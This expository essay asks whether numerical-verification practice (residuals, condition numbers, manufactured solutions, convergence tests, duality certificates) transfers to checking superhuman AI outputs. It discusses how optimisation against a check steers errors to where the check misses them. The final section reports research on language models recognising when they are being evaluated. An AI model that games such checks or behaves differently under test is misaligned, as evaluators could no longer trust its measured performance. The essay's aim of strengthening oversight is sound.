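# Whether numerical-verification practice transfers to evaluating superhuman AI outputs

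## How are scientific codes checked when nobody knows the right answer, and why apply this to AI?

Numerical verification is the set of methods scientists and engineers use to decide whether to trust a computed answer that nobody knew beforehand. A simulation of the air around a wing or the next century of climate produces numbers that no one could work out by hand and that often no instrument has measured. People who rely on these simulations can still check whether the numbers satisfy the equations they should and whether quantities that should stay constant do. Sometimes they can also run a slower or independently written program on the same problem. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) also meet outputs that they cannot judge by looking at them, and some have begun to borrow these methods. Whether the methods work for AI depends on what kind of output the AI produces and how it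 produced it.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. For a program that adds up invoices, a pocket calculator will do. Many scientific programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use, which testers call the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker argued that usable oracles are the exception, and that testers make do with partial oracles, which rule out some wrong answers without supplying the right one. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. You may not know the answer offhand, but you can immediately reject 7,000,000.

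An ocean model is a large-scale example of the difficulty. Given an initial state, it returns a later state of the whole ocean, and no one can look up the correct one. *Property Testing for Ocean Models* (Cherian, 2025) explains that such a model has to solve the equations of fluid motion on a rotating planet, which express the conservation of momentum, mass, heat and salt, together with a formula that gives the density of seawater from its temperature and salinity. Nobody has proved that these equations have unique solutions. The motions range in size from about 5,000 kilometres to about a micrometre, but a global model's grid spacing is roughly ten to a hundred kilometres, so crude approximate formulas called parameterisations stand in for everything smaller.

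Comparing a simulation with the real ocean can miss faults in the code because, as Cherian points out, errors can compensate for one another. For example, a model that takes in too much heat at the surface and also mixes too much of it downwards may still match measured surface temperatures.

Some quantities cannot be measured, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The second version of the Community Earth System Model (CESM2), a widely used climate model, put it above 5°C. *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a check against the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest stretch of the last ice age. CESM2 simulated a much colder climate than scientists infer from natural records of the period. By swapping versions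 of the cloud scheme, Zhu and colleagues traced the excess cold to the new treatment of cloud particles and ice formation. Most of it disappeared when they removed an inappropriate cap on the number of ice particles and shortened the time step in the cloud calculation.

Day-to-day checking of climate code relies on comparison with the program's own earlier output. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that regression tests often require a rerun to reproduce that output down to the last bit. A new compiler or machine can break the match even when nothing is wrong, because tiny rounding differences grow in a chaotic system. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes an ensemble consistency test for these cases. The testers collect many outputs of the accepted version, measure how much they vary,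 and pass a new output if it is statistically consistent with that spread. Altuntas and colleagues note that a pass means the new results are indistinguishable from the old ones, not that they are correct. The test would therefore miss a fault that was already in the accepted version.

The lack of an oracle has let software faults mislead scientists. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies and found reports of scientists who retracted published work because of software faults, and of geoscience packages that gave plausible results but differed from one another in essential ways. In other cases, scientists thought they had to change the physics in their model, then discovered that small coding faults had caused the problem.

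### Verification and validation

Those scientists had mistaken a failure of verification for a failure of validation. Verification is checking that a computation correctly solves the stated equations or meets the stated specification. Validation is checking, by observation or experiment, that the equations or specification fit the world and the purpose. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* reproduces similar definitions, which the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics set for flow simulation in a 1998 guide. The guide ties validation to the model's intended use, so the same simulation can be good enough for one job and not for another. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation* gives the example of an aircraft engineer who needs only the general pattern of shock waves for an early concept but an accurate pressure figure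 for the detailed design.

A program can pass verification and still be of little use. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook describes collision-avoidance software he looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its developers had formally verified that it would work if the two aircraft flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Cook remarks that aircraft flying this predictably would not need the software. The CESM2 case involves both verification and validation. Checking the model against ice-age evidence is validation, but one of the two faults behind the excess cold, the long time step, was numerical, and a verification study might have found it without any ice-age data.

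In machine learning, "validation" also commonly means scoring a model on held-back data of the same kind as its training data. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two meanings in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, because a good score on such data does not establish that the model suits its purpose.

Verification without an oracle works through relations that a correct answer must satisfy. The main techniques are these:

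- The residual is the amount by which a candidate answer fails to satisfy its equation, and anyone who has both can compute it.
- Refinement means repeating the calculation on a finer grid or with a shorter time step, to see whether the answers converge at the rate that theory predicts.
- To use a planted solution, the tester picks an answer first, constructs a problem that has it as the solution, and runs the code on that problem.
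- An invariant is a quantity or property that every correct answer must preserve, such as total energy.
- A metamorphic relation connects the correct answers to related inputs: if the tester turns an ocean basin through 90 degrees, the simulated currents should turn with it.
- In a comparison of codes, separately written programs solve the same problem and the tester looks for disagreement.
- A spot check repeats a sample of the cases on a trusted solver, a slower method whose errors people understand well enough for it to serve as the reference.
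- A certificate is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer without trusting whoever produced it.

### False passes and false alarms

Every check of this kind can accept a wrong output (a false pass, which Kaner calls a "miss") or reject a correct one (a false alarm). In his paper *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and then returns 4 passes a test that checks only the sum, while a network printer that is correctly printing someone else's long document fails a test that allows it one minute to produce a page. Kaner follows the tester Doug Hoffman in holding that no oracle avoids both errors, because nobody can write down everything that should be true of a machine before and after a test.

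A numerical check depends heavily on its tolerance, the largest discrepancy it accepts. Computer arithmetic rounds, so an energy total that should stay constant will drift slightly even in a correct code. If the tolerance is too tight, this drift causes false alarms, and if it is too loose, the check misses small real errors. The word "sound" is best avoided here because its meaning varies in the literature. In testing, a sound check is often one that raises no false alarms, whereas in proof theory a sound system never lets a false statement pass.

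### Why evaluators of AI face a similar problem

An output is superhuman if the available human evaluators cannot directly judge whether it is correct, so the label depends on the evaluators as much as on the machine. By this definition, ocean models produced superhuman output long before anyone applied the phrase to AI.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) observe in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that human judgement is a poor substitute for the truth once a model outperforms people. In chess, their standard example, anyone can see which program won, but no human can say with authority whether its twenty-third move was right. Their method, which they class as a form of metamorphic testing and a numerical analyst would recognise, is to look for relations that the unknown correct answers must obey, then search for inputs on which the model breaks them. For example, exchanging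 the two sides in a chess position produces an equivalent position, so the model should give both the same evaluation. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, although nobody can tell which, and both may be wrong even if they agree.

How much such a search can establish varies with the output, and three kinds behave differently enough to need separate treatment.

Solver-like output is an AI's prediction of a quantity that a known equation or a slower solver also determines. Jakeman and colleagues discuss a neural network that uses an ice sheet's thickness and the friction beneath it to predict how fast the ice flows. Its developers trained it on results from a conventional ice-sheet model. Such a fast learned approximation is called a surrogate. Anyone who doubts a particular prediction can run the slower conventional model on the same case.

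Output with a specification is a program, mathematical construction or proof that must meet an exact stated condition. If an AI writes a proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant, Lean checks every step mechanically and rejects the proof if any step fails, however the AI arrived at it. Cook considers it far more likely that the user has asked for a proof of the wrong statement, which is a failure of validation, than that the proof assistant has accepted a false one.

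Open-ended output is a research claim, plan or judgement for which no complete specification exists. Fluri and colleagues, for example, asked language models to decide whether a defendant should get bail. People disagree about the right decision, and no one learns whether a jailed suspect would have offended again. Some relations still hold, such as that a longer criminal record should not improve the defendant's chances. But a model could satisfy every such relation and still decide most cases badly.

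### The argument for transfer

The case for carrying numerical practice over to AI has four premises:

1. Numerical analysts justify trust in answers that they could not have produced by hand.
2. They do so through relations that a correct answer must satisfy.
3. AI outputs satisfy comparable relations when they are correct.
4. The relations stay informative when the producer is more capable than the checker and is rewarded for passing.

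If all four hold, an evaluator may trust an AI's answer on the same grounds as an engineer trusts a flow simulation.

Premises 1 and 2 describe an existing practice but somewhat overstate its rigour. According to Kanewala and Bieman, scientific developers rarely test their code systematically for faults. The NPARC Alliance concedes that verification and validation give no formal estimate of the error for conditions beyond those that experiments have covered, and that the best one can do is point to the verification results and the most similar validated case. In *On Getting The “Right” Answer*, the computer scientist Dan Reed argues that scientists should treat each run of a very large code as an experiment, repeating and perturbing it until they know how far to believe it. Trust in a simulation also draws on knowledge of how the code works. A small residual or a conserved energy total reassures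 the code's developers because they derived the equations from conservation laws and chose a method whose errors they had analysed.

Premise 3 is in dispute because learned models supply less of that background. Jakeman and colleagues write that neural networks generally have no known rate of convergence, and that their error often stops falling because training has settled on a poor local solution. Developers currently verify such models by scoring them on data kept out of training, which Jakeman and colleagues consider insufficient. They still expect the older principles to be adaptable, but they are discussing the favourable case, in which the model predicts a physical system with known equations. The doubt is greater for bail decisions, because it is unclear whether enough relations exist to determine the answer.

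The dispute over premise 4 is about where errors occur. A coding mistake in an ocean model has no tendency to fall where the tests would miss it. Optimisation against a check, meaning training, search or selection that rewards passing the check, changes this whether or not the system intends to deceive, because an error the check misses earns the same reward as a correct answer. Numerical analysts know a mild form of this problem from calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters to agree better with experiment. The NPARC Alliance warns that calibration may make a code less general, and Jakeman and colleagues insist on validating with data not used in calibration or training. That precaution requires unused evidence, which an evaluator of AI may not have.

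Four questions therefore apply to each technique. What structure must a problem have for the technique to apply? How often does it pass wrong answers or reject correct ones? How much work does it take compared with producing the answer? Does it stay reliable when a system is optimised to pass it?

Bit-for-bit regression testing checks whether a program's output exactly matches an earlier output that someone already trusts. It can raise false alarms after harmless changes of compiler or hardware, and it misses any fault that the old version shares. The test takes only one more run and a comparison. But it fails completely when a program is optimised to pass it, because a program that merely stored and printed the reference output would pass. It also can't check a new theorem or research plan, because there is no earlier output to compare with.

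## When does satisfying the equation show that an answer is right?

A checker can calculate a residual without an earlier output to compare with. If someone proposes x = 3 as a solution of x² = 10, the residual is 1, the difference between the two sides. For a system of linear equations, written Ax = b, A is the table of coefficients, x the list of unknowns and b the list of required totals. The residual of a candidate x̂ is r = b − Ax̂. With 10,000 unknowns, computing the residual takes about 100 million multiplications, whereas solving the system by ordinary elimination takes more than 300 billion.

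A residual of exactly zero means that the candidate solves the equation. In practice, computers round, so the residual is small but not zero. The user wants to know the error, which is the distance between the candidate and the true answer. To infer a small error from a small residual, the checker needs a stability result, a theorem that limits how far the solution can move when the equation changes slightly.

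### The condition number

For linear equations the stability result takes two lines of algebra. If x is the true solution, then A(x − x̂) = r, so the error is A⁻¹r and its size is at most ‖A⁻¹‖·‖r‖, where the double bars measure size. Also, b = Ax, so ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖·‖x‖. Combining the two gives

relative error ≤ κ(A) · ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ(A) = ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖.

The condition number κ(A) depends only on the coefficients of A. It is the largest factor by which the relative error can exceed the relative residual.

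With A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]] and b = (2, 2.0001), the equations are x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, and the solution is (1, 1). The candidate (2, 0) satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by 0.0001. Its relative residual is only about 0.00004, but its relative error is 100%. The condition number is about 40,000, so the inequality allows an error of up to 141% and gives no assurance that the candidate is close to the solution.

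On a graph the two equations are almost the same line, so any point near that line almost satisfies both. A tolerance of one part in a thousand on the relative residual would accept (11, −9), which is wrong by 1,000%. When a search rewards small residuals, correcting an error along the line adds almost nothing to the reward.

### Differential equations

The same reasoning applies when the unknown is a whole curve or field. For example, the steady temperature u along a rod of length 1, with a heat source f and both ends held at zero, satisfies −u″ = f. The error of any candidate that is zero at both ends satisfies the same equation with the residual in place of f, so the root-mean-square error is at most the root-mean-square residual divided by π². A residual of 0.01 guarantees an error of about 0.001 or less. Numerical analysts call a bound computed from the candidate itself an a posteriori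 error estimate. Many engineering codes estimate the error in each cell of the grid and refine the grid where the estimate is largest.

Other equations amplify errors instead of damping them. The equation u′ = u − 1 with u = 1 at the start has the solution u = 1 for all time. The curve u = 1 + 0.001(eᵗ − 1) starts at the same value and has a residual of only 0.001 at every moment, but by t = 10 it has reached 23. Chaotic systems such as the atmosphere also amplify small disturbances, so a small residual doesn't show that a forecast for a particular day far ahead is accurate.

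### Networks trained to have a small residual

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and returns an approximate solution there. Training reduces the average squared residual at sampled points, called collocation points, along with penalties for missing the initial and boundary conditions. Jakeman and colleagues count PINNs among surrogates, although training one requires no solved examples. Because training rewards a small residual, PINNs directly test the fourth premise, that a relation stays informative when the producer is rewarded for satisfying it.

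In theory, nearly satisfying the equation implies a small error under certain conditions. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024), a review, splits the total error into three parts: how small a residual the chosen type of network can reach, how well the sampled points represent the whole domain, and how well training minimizes the loss. These parts bound the error only if the equation's solutions are stable. For one class of boundary-value problem, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the loss is near its minimum if and only if the error is small. That result concerns the residual over the whole domain. To extend it to a network trained on sampled points, the survey assumes that training finds the best possible fit to those points.

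A solution can satisfy the equation perfectly at every sampled point and still be wrong. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trained networks on the convection equation, which moves a starting wave along at a fixed speed. They used a speed of 50, a common choice in work on PINN failures, and a grid of 400 collocation points inside the domain. The trained network returned zero over most of the domain instead of a moving wave.

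A network can easily settle on zero because zero satisfies the convection equation exactly. Zero conflicts only with the starting wave, so the network has to violate the equation somewhere between the start and the flat region. Andersen and Matsubara plotted the residual there and found that it was large except at the collocation points, where it dipped. When they measured the loss at 10,000 random points not used in training, it stayed high while the training loss fell. This gap appeared in every failure of this type that they examined, and a checker can look for it without knowing the true solution.

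Other researchers had blamed the failures on training that gets stuck, or on the limited precision of 32-bit arithmetic. Andersen and Matsubara tested the precision explanation on the wave equation, which earlier work had solved in 64-bit arithmetic with 10,201 grid points. With 144 points, the 64-bit network failed too. It succeeded on the same 144 points once they added a penalty on steep changes in the residual, which stops the network from lowering the residual at a point while leaving it high nearby.

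One case did fit the older explanations. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solutions develop sharp fronts, a 32-bit network stalled during training, but its loss on fresh points stayed close to its loss on training points. The residual correctly indicated that the answer was poor, and higher precision fixed most of the problem.

Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, reach a compatible conclusion by proof. They show that standard training can overfit severely, using examples in which the network's derivatives grow without limit. Adding a small penalty on the size of the network's weights makes the residual at the sampled points representative of the residual elsewhere, but it does not ensure convergence to an actual solution. For linear equations, they obtain that convergence by adding a further penalty that controls the network's derivatives.

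A low residual can also mislead when the conditions that single out one solution carry too little weight. For example, any constant temperature satisfies the heat equation without a source, so a residual that leaves out the initial and boundary conditions can be zero for infinitely many wrong temperatures as well as the right one. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) reports that a PINN trained mainly on the equation's residual reduced it almost to zero while the temperatures remained far from the exact ones. The paper calls this "residual hallucination" and points out that a network can match a function closely without matching its second derivatives, on which the residual depends. Doumèche and colleagues prove that networks of the common type can approximate any smooth function together with its derivatives, so a lack of capacity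 is unlikely to be the reason, but training on the residual need not find such an approximation.

### Bounds that hold for every candidate

Some problems have a mathematical bound that no candidate answer can pass, however it was produced. The best-known example in physics is the variational principle, which applies to the energy of a quantum system's lowest-energy state, or ground state. Physicists often guess a trial state with adjustable parameters and calculate its average energy E. Any trial state is a combination of the system's true energy states, and E is the weighted average of their energies. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so E is never below the true ground-state energy E₀. Of two trial states, the one with the lower energy therefore gives the better estimate of E₀, and a producer can make its estimate look better only by bringing it closer to the true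 value.

The bound is one-sided, so an energy of −9.9 proves that E₀ is −9.9 or lower, but E₀ could be much lower. To judge how much lower, physicists use the variance of the energy, which is zero when the trial state is exactly one of the system's energy states. The variance is a squared residual that measures how far the trial state is from satisfying the equation that defines those states. As with linear equations, the residual gives an error bound only with additional knowledge. If the second-lowest energy is known to be at least ε, and E is below ε, then E₀ is no lower than E − Var E/(ε − E). With E = −9.9, ε = −9 and a variance of 0.09, E₀ must lie between −10.0 and −9.9. The distance to the next energy level has the same role here as the stability constant, and it is unknown for hard problems.

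Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, offer an empirical substitute called the V-score:

V-score = N · Var E / (E − E∞)²

Here N is the number of spins or particles and E∞ is the average energy of a random state, which sets the scale's zero point. On systems small or simple enough for exact methods, the V-score predicted the order of magnitude of the relative energy error across very different models and algorithms. *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing* (2026) found a similar proportionality in its own data and treats the score as a rough proxy for the error.

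Wu and colleagues then applied the score where no exact answer exists. One-dimensional chains scored below 10⁻⁸, which suggests that existing methods handle them very well. On some lattices with conflicting magnetic interactions, the best available results scored above 10⁻², so Wu and colleagues infer that the energies are accurate to one or two digits at most. This inference extends a pattern from solvable systems to unsolvable ones, where it might not hold. They say that a score provably valid in every case is unlikely to exist, because it could also be used to solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

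The V-score is also known to pass some wrong answers. Excited states, those above the ground state, have zero variance too, so a method that lands on one gets a perfect score with the wrong energy. Wu and colleagues show that the score can underestimate the error by any amount, but that there is a limit to how far it can overestimate it. For each system, they select the result with the lowest energy as the best, rather than the one with the lowest V-score. This choice matters under optimisation because minimising the energy pushes a search towards the ground state, whereas minimising the V-score could lead it to settle on any excited state.

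In optimisation problems, the best possible value can often be bounded from both above and below. For example, a farmer mixes x kilograms of a feed that costs £2 per kilogram with y kilograms of one that costs £3. The mixture must contain enough protein, x + y ≥ 4, and enough of a vitamin, x + 3y ≥ 6. A program returns x = 4 and y = 1, which costs £11. Adding 1.5 times the protein requirement to 0.5 times the vitamin requirement gives 2x + 3y ≥ 9. The left side is the cost, so no acceptable mixture costs less than £9, and the program's mixture costs at most £2 more than the cheapest one.

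The difference between the cost of a proposal and such a lower bound is the duality gap. The mixture x = 3, y = 1 costs exactly £9, so its gap is zero and it is optimal. The two multipliers are a certificate that anyone can check by repeating the addition, regardless of who produced them. A bad choice of multipliers weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. The gap bounds the loss in cost without a stability constant, although a small gap doesn't mean that the quantities are close to the best ones. In non-convex problems, where the choices may include whole numbers or separate regions, a gap can remain even at the true optimum, so insisting on a zero gap would cause false alarms.

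These guarantees apply to exact quantities, and a computed estimate can violate them. Many of the methods that Wu and colleagues compare estimate the energy by averaging over randomly sampled configurations. Suppose the true ground-state energy is −100, a trial state's exact energy is −99.9, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.3. About 37% of estimates will fall below −100, even though the variational principle means the exact energy cannot. If a researcher makes 20 such estimates and keeps the lowest, it will almost certainly be below −100. Re-estimating the selected state's energy on fresh samples removes the selection bias but leaves some noise. Rounding errors can also violate a bound, unless the program uses interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds those errors.

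### A reward that includes the residual

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, used the residual as part of a training reward for language models that write solvers. They first trained the models on working programs from 71 standard numerical schemes. The models then wrote new programs for eight families of equations, and an automatic verifier ran each program on hidden cases and scored the field it returned. Training made high-scoring programs more likely.

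The reward is the product of three factors, so a low value of any one drags down the whole:

- The validity gate is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise.
- The accuracy factor is exp(−L/0.05), where L is the normalised error compared with a hidden reference solution. An error of 5% reduces it to 0.37.
- The residual factor is exp(−D/2), where D is the relative difference between the residual of the program's answer and that of the reference solution.

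The residual factor is highest when the program's residual equals the reference's. It falls to 0.61 if the program's residual is twice the reference's, or if it is zero. Cai and colleagues designed it this way because the reference is an approximation on a grid and so has a residual too, and they did not want to reward a program for going below it. This is a sensible precaution given the PINN failures, since an unusually small residual may come from a trivial answer such as zero everywhere. But the design also penalises a program that is more accurate than the reference. The factor can therefore be used to train a model to match a trusted solver on these problems, but not to identify a model that has surpassed that solver.

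Cai and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if its error was at most 1%. A 7-billion-parameter model went from no successes on the eight families to succeeding in 68% of single attempts, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model that Anthropic has since superseded, succeeded 24% of the time when it had to write the program without revising it. The comparison favours the smaller models, which had trained on these families, and it excludes the debugging that programming normally involves.

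On ten equations absent from training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 57% of cases in at least one of eight attempts, up from 28% before the reward-based stage. It still struggled with several of these equations, including the Korteweg–De Vries equation for shallow-water waves. Cai and colleagues also trained the model with the validity gate alone and with validity and accuracy together. Adding accuracy raised the single-attempt success rate on the eight training families from 58% to 71%. This is evidence that the accuracy factor helps, though that factor requires a reference solution. The comparison doesn't show how much the residual factor contributes.

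### Programs, proofs and policies

To use a residual outside numerical work, an evaluator would need a measure of how far an output falls short of its requirements and a stability result that bounds the harm or error in terms of that shortfall.

For a program, the residual could be the share of test inputs on which it breaks its specification. There is usually no stability constant, because one wrong character can ruin the result on inputs the tests didn't cover. Random testing can partly replace it. If a program passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This limits how often the program fails but not how badly, and it doesn't hold if the program was tuned to those tests.

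For a formal proof, the residual would be the steps that the proof checker has not accepted. If the checker accepts every step, the theorem follows and no stability constant is needed. Otherwise, the number of unaccepted steps does not show how close the statement is to being true. For example, the schoolbook "proof" that 1 = 2 has only one bad step, a division by zero.

An evaluator could score a policy plan by counting the ways it exceeds its budget, breaks the law or contradicts agreed facts. Two opposite plans might both score zero, just as every point on the line x + y = 2 has a zero residual once the second equation is removed. Further requirements might rule out one of the plans. But a stability constant would have to bound the harm a plan could do while meeting every requirement, and nobody can set that bound without already knowing a good deal about the plan's consequences.

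## Can planted answers and convergence tests be used on an AI?

When no stability constant is available, a numerical analyst can often estimate the error by refining the grid. Halving the distance between grid points takes more computing time but should bring the answer closer to the true one, and the analyst can often predict from theory how much closer.

### Order of accuracy

For a well-behaved problem and a small spacing h, the error is roughly C·hᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the method's order of accuracy. If halving h reduces the error from 0.040 to 0.010, the error has fallen by a factor of 4, or 2², so the order is 2. A first-order method would have reduced the error only to 0.020.

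In ordinary use, the analyst knows the computed values but not their errors. Suppose a second-order program returns 1.040 on the coarse grid and 1.010 on the fine one. The coarse error is four times the fine error, so if u is the true value, 1.040 − u = 4(1.010 − u), which gives u = 1.000. This calculation, called Richardson extrapolation, gives a better answer and an estimate of the fine grid's error, 0.010.

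The calculation assumes the order, but a third grid can test that assumption. With the spacing doubled again, a second-order program should return about 1.160. The differences between successive values are 0.120 and 0.030, a ratio of 4. A different ratio may mean that the grids are too coarse for the formula, that the solution contains a shock wave or similar feature, or that the program has a bug.

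A program can produce a perfect ratio and still solve the wrong equation. If a programmer types 2.1 where the equation has 2.0, the answers will still converge at second order, but to the solution of a different equation. To catch this mistake, the tester needs a problem with a known answer.

### Manufactured solutions

Planted solutions supply such problems. Numerical analysts call this the method of manufactured solutions. For the heated rod, where −u″ = f and both ends are held at zero, the tester might pick u = sin(πx). Differentiating it twice gives −π² sin(πx), so the heat source that produces this temperature is f = π² sin(πx). The tester runs the program with that source and compares the output with sin(πx). The same approach works for equations that nobody can solve, because differentiating a formula is mechanical. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code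 Verification*, stresses that the planted solution need not be physically realistic, since the test concerns only the mathematics.

The table gives the error at the middle of the rod, where the true value is 1, for a standard second-order program and for a copy with a bug. The bug sets the temperature to zero one grid point before the right-hand end.

| Spacing h | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
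|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | 0.165 |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 0.080 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.040 |

The faulty program's error also shrinks on finer grids, so a tester who looked only for improvement would pass it. But the error halves at each refinement when it should fall by a factor of 4, so the program is first-order. Roache notes that an inconsistency at a single boundary point can reduce the whole solution to first-order accuracy even when it barely changes the size of the error.

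A poorly chosen planted solution can hide a bug. Suppose the problem fixes the slope, instead of the temperature, at the right-hand end, and the programmer has used a first-order formula for the slope by mistake. The main error in that formula is proportional to u″ at the end of the rod, which is zero for sin(πx), so the program would look second-order and the test would miss the bug. Planting u = eˣ would expose it. Roache's rule is that the planted solution should exercise every term in the error.

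*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) reports a blind test of the method. Salari had developed and verified a program for fluid flow. Knupp inserted mistakes into it, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what Knupp had done. According to Roache, there were 21 cases, including one placebo with no mistake and several in which the mistake lay outside the solution itself, such as a wrong time step. Salari detected all ten coding mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. As expected, Salari did not detect several formal mistakes that did not affect the order of convergence.

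The method caught all ten mistakes, but ten is a small sample. If they were a random draw from all such mistakes, the method could still miss up to about a quarter of all such mistakes, at 95% confidence. Knupp also chose the kinds of mistakes programmers make, and did not search for ones the method would miss.

The method has also found mistakes that nobody planted. In *Verification of Transport Codes by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Pautz applied it to Attila, a Los Alamos National Laboratory program that calculates how radiation travels through matter. He found coding mistakes in the routines that read the input and in the handling of some boundary data. In other runs, he had fed the planted source into the program too crudely, which lowered the observed order of convergence and caused a false alarm. He had also expected several quantities to converge at third order, but they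 converged at second. The expectation was wrong because the earlier analysis had covered only one spatial dimension.

Manufactured solutions work for two reasons. Pautz explains that the program treats real and artificial problems the same way, so a mistake that affects one will affect the other. Theory also predicts how fast the error should shrink as the grid is refined, so a tester can detect a mistake too small to notice on any single grid.

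### The same tests on learned models

The second reason mostly fails for a surrogate, because neural networks generally lack known convergence rates and their training often stalls. Jakeman and colleagues add that there is no standard way to refine a network. Halving h is a single well-defined step, but a developer with four times as much data has no rule for how much wider or deeper to make the network.

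Richardson extrapolation can mislead when the error doesn't shrink at the assumed rate. Suppose a surrogate model trained on 1,000 simulations predicts that a glacier will move 10.8 metres, and a version trained on 4,000 predicts 10.4. If the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, as random sampling error does, the extrapolated answer is 10.0 metres, and a version trained on 16,000 should predict 10.2. If training has stalled, that version may instead predict 10.39, and the extrapolated answer has no basis.

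Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers measure the variation directly by retraining the model on different samples of data and from different random starting points, then reporting how much its error changes on independent data. They also recommend reporting convergence tests even where no theory exists, because a steady fall in error is still some evidence. The theory is already good enough for convergence-based verification of some simpler models, such as Gaussian processes, which interpolate statistically between known points.

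They also recommend a planted-answer test. The developer fills a network with random parameters, uses it to generate artificial data, trains a fresh network on that data, and checks whether it recovers the original's parameters or predictions. A failure would point to a fault in the training procedure. A success is less informative, because this type of network can represent the planted function but might not be able to represent the behaviour of a real ice sheet.

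Manufactured problems are also harder to use on surrogates. A conventional solver applies the same formulas to a realistic temperature field and an absurd one, but a surrogate has learned from realistic cases, so its failure on an absurd field may be irrelevant to how it performs in use. The tester therefore has to plant solutions that resemble real ones, which are harder to construct.

### Planted problems for language models

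When the output has a specification, testers can often start with an answer and build the problem from it. For example, they can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, or differentiate a formula and ask for the integral. The tester then knows an answer even if no human could solve the problem, so this method can be used to evaluate superhuman output.

Results on these problems are hard to generalize to others. Differentiating a short formula often gives a longer one, so a set of integrals built this way contains many long questions with short answers. A model could do well by exploiting this pattern and still do badly on integrals that arise in physics. A language model can also use different procedures for different questions, even though it runs the same matrix multiplications on all of them. It may recall one answer from its training data and work another out, so success on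 the first question is weak evidence that it will succeed on the second.

A score on planted problems is therefore a statistical estimate of the model's success rate on problems of the same kind. Suppose a model solves 98% of a large planted set, and 20% of its real tasks are of a type that the set lacks. Its success rate in use could be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. The tester also has no predicted rate of improvement to compare with, and so sees only whether each answer is right.

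Testers can also plant errors. If an AI reviewer finds 8 of 10 errors planted in a long proof, along with 20 others, a simple estimate is that the proof had 25 errors of its own and that 5 remain. This assumes that the original errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the original errors, there were 50 and 30 remain. People tend to plant errors they can think of, so the planted ones are likely to be easier to find.

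Many questions can't be built around a planted answer, so sandwiching uses experts instead. Researchers choose a task on which experts can establish the answers, such as diagnosis from medical records, and give it to overseers who lack that expertise. The overseers work with a model whose capability lies between theirs and the experts', hence the name. The experts' answers are used only for scoring, and the overseers never see them.

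A good score for the overseers doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, because they may overturn correct answers almost as often as they fix wrong ones. Suppose the overseers alone answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, the model alone answers 70, and together they answer 74. The overseers may have corrected 6 of the model's errors and spoiled 2 of its correct answers, or they may have corrected 24 and spoiled 20. For this reason, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which studies attempts to improve on a vote among a model's own answers, recommends counting these "rescues" and "regressions" separately.

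Sandwiching can cover some open-ended output if the experts agree, but nobody can run it on output that even the experts can't judge. An evaluator who relies on it there must assume that an oversight method that worked across a small gap in ability will work across a larger one. The errors experts can recognise may also differ in kind from the ones they can't.

### When a model can recognise a test

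A flow simulation cannot respond to being tested, but language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about every record, chosen for that model from a pool of 20. One question in the pool was whether the requester already seemed to know what a good response would look like, as anyone who has planted an answer would.

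Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. All three companies have since released newer models.

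These scores depend partly on how the researchers collected the records. Models from every family rated sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions produced by other models, and which model produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The real-use records also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Because they asked the models directly, Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on awareness, though they note that a model might answer dishonestly.

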